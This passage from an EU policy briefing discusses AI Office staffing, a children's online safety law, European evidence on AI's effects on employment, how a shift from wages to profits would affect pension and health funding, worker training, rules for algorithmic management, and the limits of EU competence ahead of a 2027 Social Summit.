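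Extra staff would make a difference sooner. The AI Office had about 125 people in 2025, and only some of them work on the safety of models. Another 100 at an assumed €150,000 each would cost €15 million a year, less than 0.01% of the average annual budget in Costa's November version. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because people who can test advanced models can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. National governments could lend their own specialists, and their leaders could offer this at Alden Biesen without waiting for the budget.

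The limits for children are part of the EU Kids Act, which von der Leyen announced in the same September speech. Soares and Jahangir reported that she wants to keep children under 13 off social media and expects the law to also cover AI chatbots and some games. In March, the leaders could set a deadline for this law more easily than for the other possible new safety laws, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory.

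## Jobs, the European social model and the 2027 Social Summit

If Costa's plans hold, European leaders will discuss AI's effects on work at least twice in 2027, at Alden Biesen in February and at a Social Summit. As of 6 December there is no sign of a date, place or organiser for the Social Summit. Studies of European workers and firms have mostly found small effects on employment so far, though some companies may already be hiring fewer young people. The larger worry is how to fund Europe's pensions and health care, since much of that money comes from wages.

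### Costa's speech and the Social Summit

Costa spoke in Brussels on 2 December at an event for EuroComment, a briefing service that covers European Council meetings. He said EU leaders must keep Europe safe and open to new members, make its economy stronger and guide how technology changes it. The Brussels Times quoted him as saying that AI "will redefine Europe's social model". He added that AI's impact on that model and on employment would be a central theme of a Social Summit in 2027.

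In Dublin, according to Xinhua, he had described the theme as AI's impact on society, which could also include children's use of chatbots or false news. The December version is narrower and gives trade unions and employers something more definite to prepare for. Costa also asked for a "human-centred approach", in which new technology comes with rules, respect for people's rights and agreements between countries, but almost any policy would fit that description.

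The event is probably not the Tripartite Social Summit, where EU leaders meet European employer and union organisations. It meets twice a year, according to the Council of the EU's *Main messages from the Tripartite Social Summit of 14 October 2026* (2026), whereas Costa spoke of a single summit.

A likelier model is the Porto Social Summit of May 2021, which Costa hosted as prime minister of Portugal. The Commission had published an action plan two months earlier, and the leaders endorsed the plan's three targets for 2030, on employment, training and poverty. The plan was meant to implement the European Pillar of Social Rights, a set of 20 principles that Parliament, the Council and the Commission proclaimed at Gothenburg in November 2017 (Council of the EU's *Social Europe*).

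The Pillar's tenth anniversary is on 17 November 2027, about nine months after the Alden Biesen meeting. The European Commission's *Communication on the European Pillar of Social Rights* (2026), published in July, called the anniversary year "a key moment to accelerate its implementation" but did not mention a summit. A summit in November would fall during Greece's presidency of the Council, while one in May, the month of the 2021 summit, would fall during Lithuania's. Portugal could also offer to host again. Its government organised a follow-up forum in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU political leaders and social partners to meet* (2025).

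If the summit follows the Porto model, it will produce a declaration and perhaps new targets, neither of them binding. Progress towards the Porto targets has been mixed. By 2025 the EU's employment rate was 76.1%, close to the target of 78%. But the number of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion had fallen by only 3.5 million since 2019, less than a quarter of the planned 15 million, although more than half of the time had passed.

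Even a non-binding text can divide governments. Sweden refused to support a declaration on social policy at La Hulpe, Belgium, in April 2024, as Agence Europe's *Meeting in La Hulpe on 15 and 16 April* reported beforehand. Austria and BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, did not sign it either.

At Alden Biesen on 5 February, the leaders could say which questions about jobs they want the Social Summit to answer. The Commission would then have some months to prepare. But the leaders could also easily use the summit as a reason to leave jobs for later and spend the February meeting on investment.

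### European evidence on AI and jobs

The Commission concluded in July that AI's overall effects on employment in the EU "appear small to date". The best European studies mostly agree, although their data predate the latest models.

The most careful of them comes from Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to change, including accounting, software development and customer support. The economists linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the tools appeared.

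They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, which is useful but hard for an employer to turn into job cuts.

A 2026 study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues looked at companies instead, using the European Investment Bank's survey. To separate the effect of AI from other strengths of the firms that adopt it, the economists matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption to predict that of the European firms. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% and found no sign that it reduced employment in the short run.

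The Commission also reported that firms making significant use of AI in 2025 were about four percentage points more likely to have expanded their workforce than firms that used none. Its source appears to be a European Central Bank blog post from March 2026. The comparison doesn't show how many jobs either group added, and growing firms may take customers, and therefore jobs, from competitors. The Commission wrote that it expects AI to accelerate employment growth, but the comparison isn't enough to support that.

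The evidence is more worrying for young people. The Commission warned that hiring for entry-level jobs could slow in some sectors. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London used job advertisements and online career profiles from 2021 to 2025 to study British firms. At firms highly exposed to AI, whose staff did work it could help with or take over, employment fell by 4.5% relative to less exposed firms, and junior employment fell by 5.8%.

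The British and Danish results don't necessarily conflict. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it could miss graduates whom companies never hired. But many of the exposed British firms are in technology and finance, where higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom also reduced hiring. Klein Teeselink's method cannot fully separate these effects from those of AI.

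There is little evidence so far that AI has destroyed many European jobs. It may still do so, since the chatbots that Danish workers used in 2024 could do much less than today's systems. A general slowdown will also make any effect harder to see. The Commission expects employment in the EU to grow by only 0.3% in 2026 and 0.4% in 2027.

### Paying for pensions and health care

Employers and workers in most EU countries pay social contributions, which are a percentage of wages. These contributions fund more than half of social protection across the EU, including pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. General taxation, much of which also falls on wages, funds most of the rest. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the money raised from wages would shrink even if the economy did not.

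An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a country's workers earn €600 billion and its companies make €400 billion in profits. Social contributions take 30% of wages, and the government collects 15% of profits in tax. In the second column of figures, €50 billion moves from wages to profits. In the third, wages fall by the same amount, but the economy grows by 5% and all the growth goes to profits. In the last column, workers and companies share the 5% growth evenly.

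| € billion (invented) | Before AI | Income moves to profits | Same, with 5% growth | 5% growth, shared evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 550 | 550 | 630 |
| Profits | 400 | 450 | 500 | 420 |
| Contributions (30% of wages) | 180 | 165 | 165 | 189 |
| Tax on profits (15%) | 60 | 67.5 | 75 | 63 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 232.5 | 240 | 252 |

With no growth, total revenue falls by €7.5 billion because the country taxes profits less heavily than wages. With 5% growth, total revenue recovers, but the pension and health funds are still €15 billion short. The government could fill the gap only by giving the funds all the extra tax on profits, which finance ministers usually want to spend on other things. If workers share in the growth, the funds gain €9 billion.

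Layoffs would make things worse. In Jornal de Negócios' *Despedimentos provocados pela IA podem gerar uma "emergência social"* (2026), a former vice-president of Portugal's Social Security Institute warned that fewer people would pay contributions and more would need support. In the example, the €50 billion of lost wages could represent a million jobs at €50,000 each. If each person who lost a job received €20,000 in benefits, spending would rise by €20 billion, more than the loss in contributions.

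It also matters who earns the profits. The Portuguese economist Luís Tavares Bravo argues in his column *Inteligência artificial exige um novo contrato social* (2026) that the risk goes deeper than unemployment alone, because productivity gains may go to a limited share of firms and workers. Some of those firms may be outside Europe. If €40 billion of the profits in the third case went to American AI suppliers that paid their tax elsewhere, the country would lose another €6 billion in tax.

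None of this has happened on a large scale yet. Employment in the EU is at a record high, and an ageing population is a more certain threat to pensions than AI. But contribution systems take years to reform, so governments have good reason to discuss the problem before they can measure it.

The obvious remedy is to fund social protection from a wider range of income. France has done this in part since 1991, with a levy that covers investment income as well as wages. A tax on robots or AI would be harder to design, because officials would have to decide which software replaces workers and which only helps them. It would also discourage businesses from using AI, when the leaders want them to use it more. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. The Commission will have to consider the subject in some form when it reviews Snabe's blueprint.

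### Training

The Commission cites a survey by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, in which 61% of European workers said they believe they will need new skills by 2029 to keep up with AI. Only 15% have had any training for it. The EU is also far from its general target, set at Porto, for 60% of adults to take part in training every year. In 2022, 39.5% did.

Portugal's plan gives an idea of the scale of the task. ECO's *Governo quer dar formação a 100 mil trabalhadores em IA* (2026) reports that the government wants to train 100,000 workers in AI, starting with a pilot of about 100 companies in Leiria. That is about 2% of the people who work in Portugal. The plan is a sensible start, especially if the government checks whether the pilot helps people keep or find jobs before it expands the courses.

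The EU's main fund for employment, education and social inclusion is the European Social Fund Plus, which has €94 billion for 2021–2027. The Commission wants to merge this kind of spending into national and regional plans in the next long-term budget. Since Costa's November version of that budget squeezes regional spending, the leaders could end up spending more on AI and less on helping workers adapt to it.

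The Commission also plans an expert group to draw up long-term scenarios for employment and study how governments could spot job losses early. If the group starts work soon, its first scenarios could be ready for a Social Summit in November, but are unlikely to be ready for one in May.

### Rules for software that manages workers

As of July, the Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act in the last quarter of 2026 and was still consulting employers and unions about it. Algorithmic management is one of the subjects. The Commission left open whether it would propose binding rules on this, and said it would consider non-binding measures such as sharing good practice.

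The AI Act already bans most systems that infer workers' emotions. Its high-risk rules, which the omnibus postponed to December 2027, cover software for monitoring workers. Employers who use such software will have to tell the workers affected and make sure a competent person oversees it. The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. For example, a human must make any decision to close a rider's account. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write that directive into national law.

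The European Trade Union Confederation wants a directive that would extend this kind of protection to all workplaces and give unions a say before an employer introduces the software. BusinessEurope opposes new legislation and says the EU should first apply its existing laws. National employers' groups can be more flexible. The head of Portugal's main business confederation promised to bring AI into the country's regular talks with government and unions in a spirit of compromise, so that everyone could benefit (RTP's *Confederação Empresarial de Portugal vai levar Inteligência Artificial à concertação social* (2026)).

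BusinessEurope has a point about timing, since nobody can yet know how well the AI Act's workplace duties work. But those duties mostly require employers to inform workers and have a manager supervise the software. A warehouse worker who learns that software sets an impossible target still has no right under the Act to negotiate it. The unions are asking for something the existing rules don't provide, and waiting until 2028 to see how those rules perform wouldn't change that.

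A new directive would take years in any case. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, about five years before the deadline for member states to write it into national law. At the same pace, rules proposed at the end of 2026 would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

### What the EU can legislate

The EU treaties leave most social policy to national governments. The table shows who can act on the main questions.

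| Question | What the EU can do | What national governments control |
|---|---|---|
| Software that manages workers | Set minimum rules by qualified majority, with Parliament | Stricter rules and most inspections |
| Training | Provide money and advice, but not harmonise national systems | Schools, courses and paid leave to study |
| Protection against dismissal | Set minimum rules if every government agrees | Notice periods and compensation |
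| Wages | Very little, because the treaty excludes pay | Minimum wages and the law on collective bargaining |
| Pensions, health care and contributions | Coordinate systems across borders; set limited minimum rules if every government agrees | Contribution rates and benefits |
| Tax on profits | Set common rules if every government agrees | Tax rates and how to spend the revenue |

The EU treaty limits what EU law can do on pay. In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice struck down two provisions of the minimum wage directive because they interfered directly with pay, though it upheld the rest. The treaty also says that EU social rules must not significantly affect the financial balance of national social security systems. An EU law that moved pension funding from wages to profits would almost certainly break that rule, even if a majority of governments wanted it.

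The EU can thus regulate a warehouse's scheduling software far more easily than it can protect the warehouse worker's pension. But each leader at Alden Biesen will head a government that can propose changes to contributions and taxes at home. In February, they could compare plans and ask the Commission to estimate how much revenue each country would lose if wages fell as a share of income. Governments would then have national estimates to discuss at the Social Summit.
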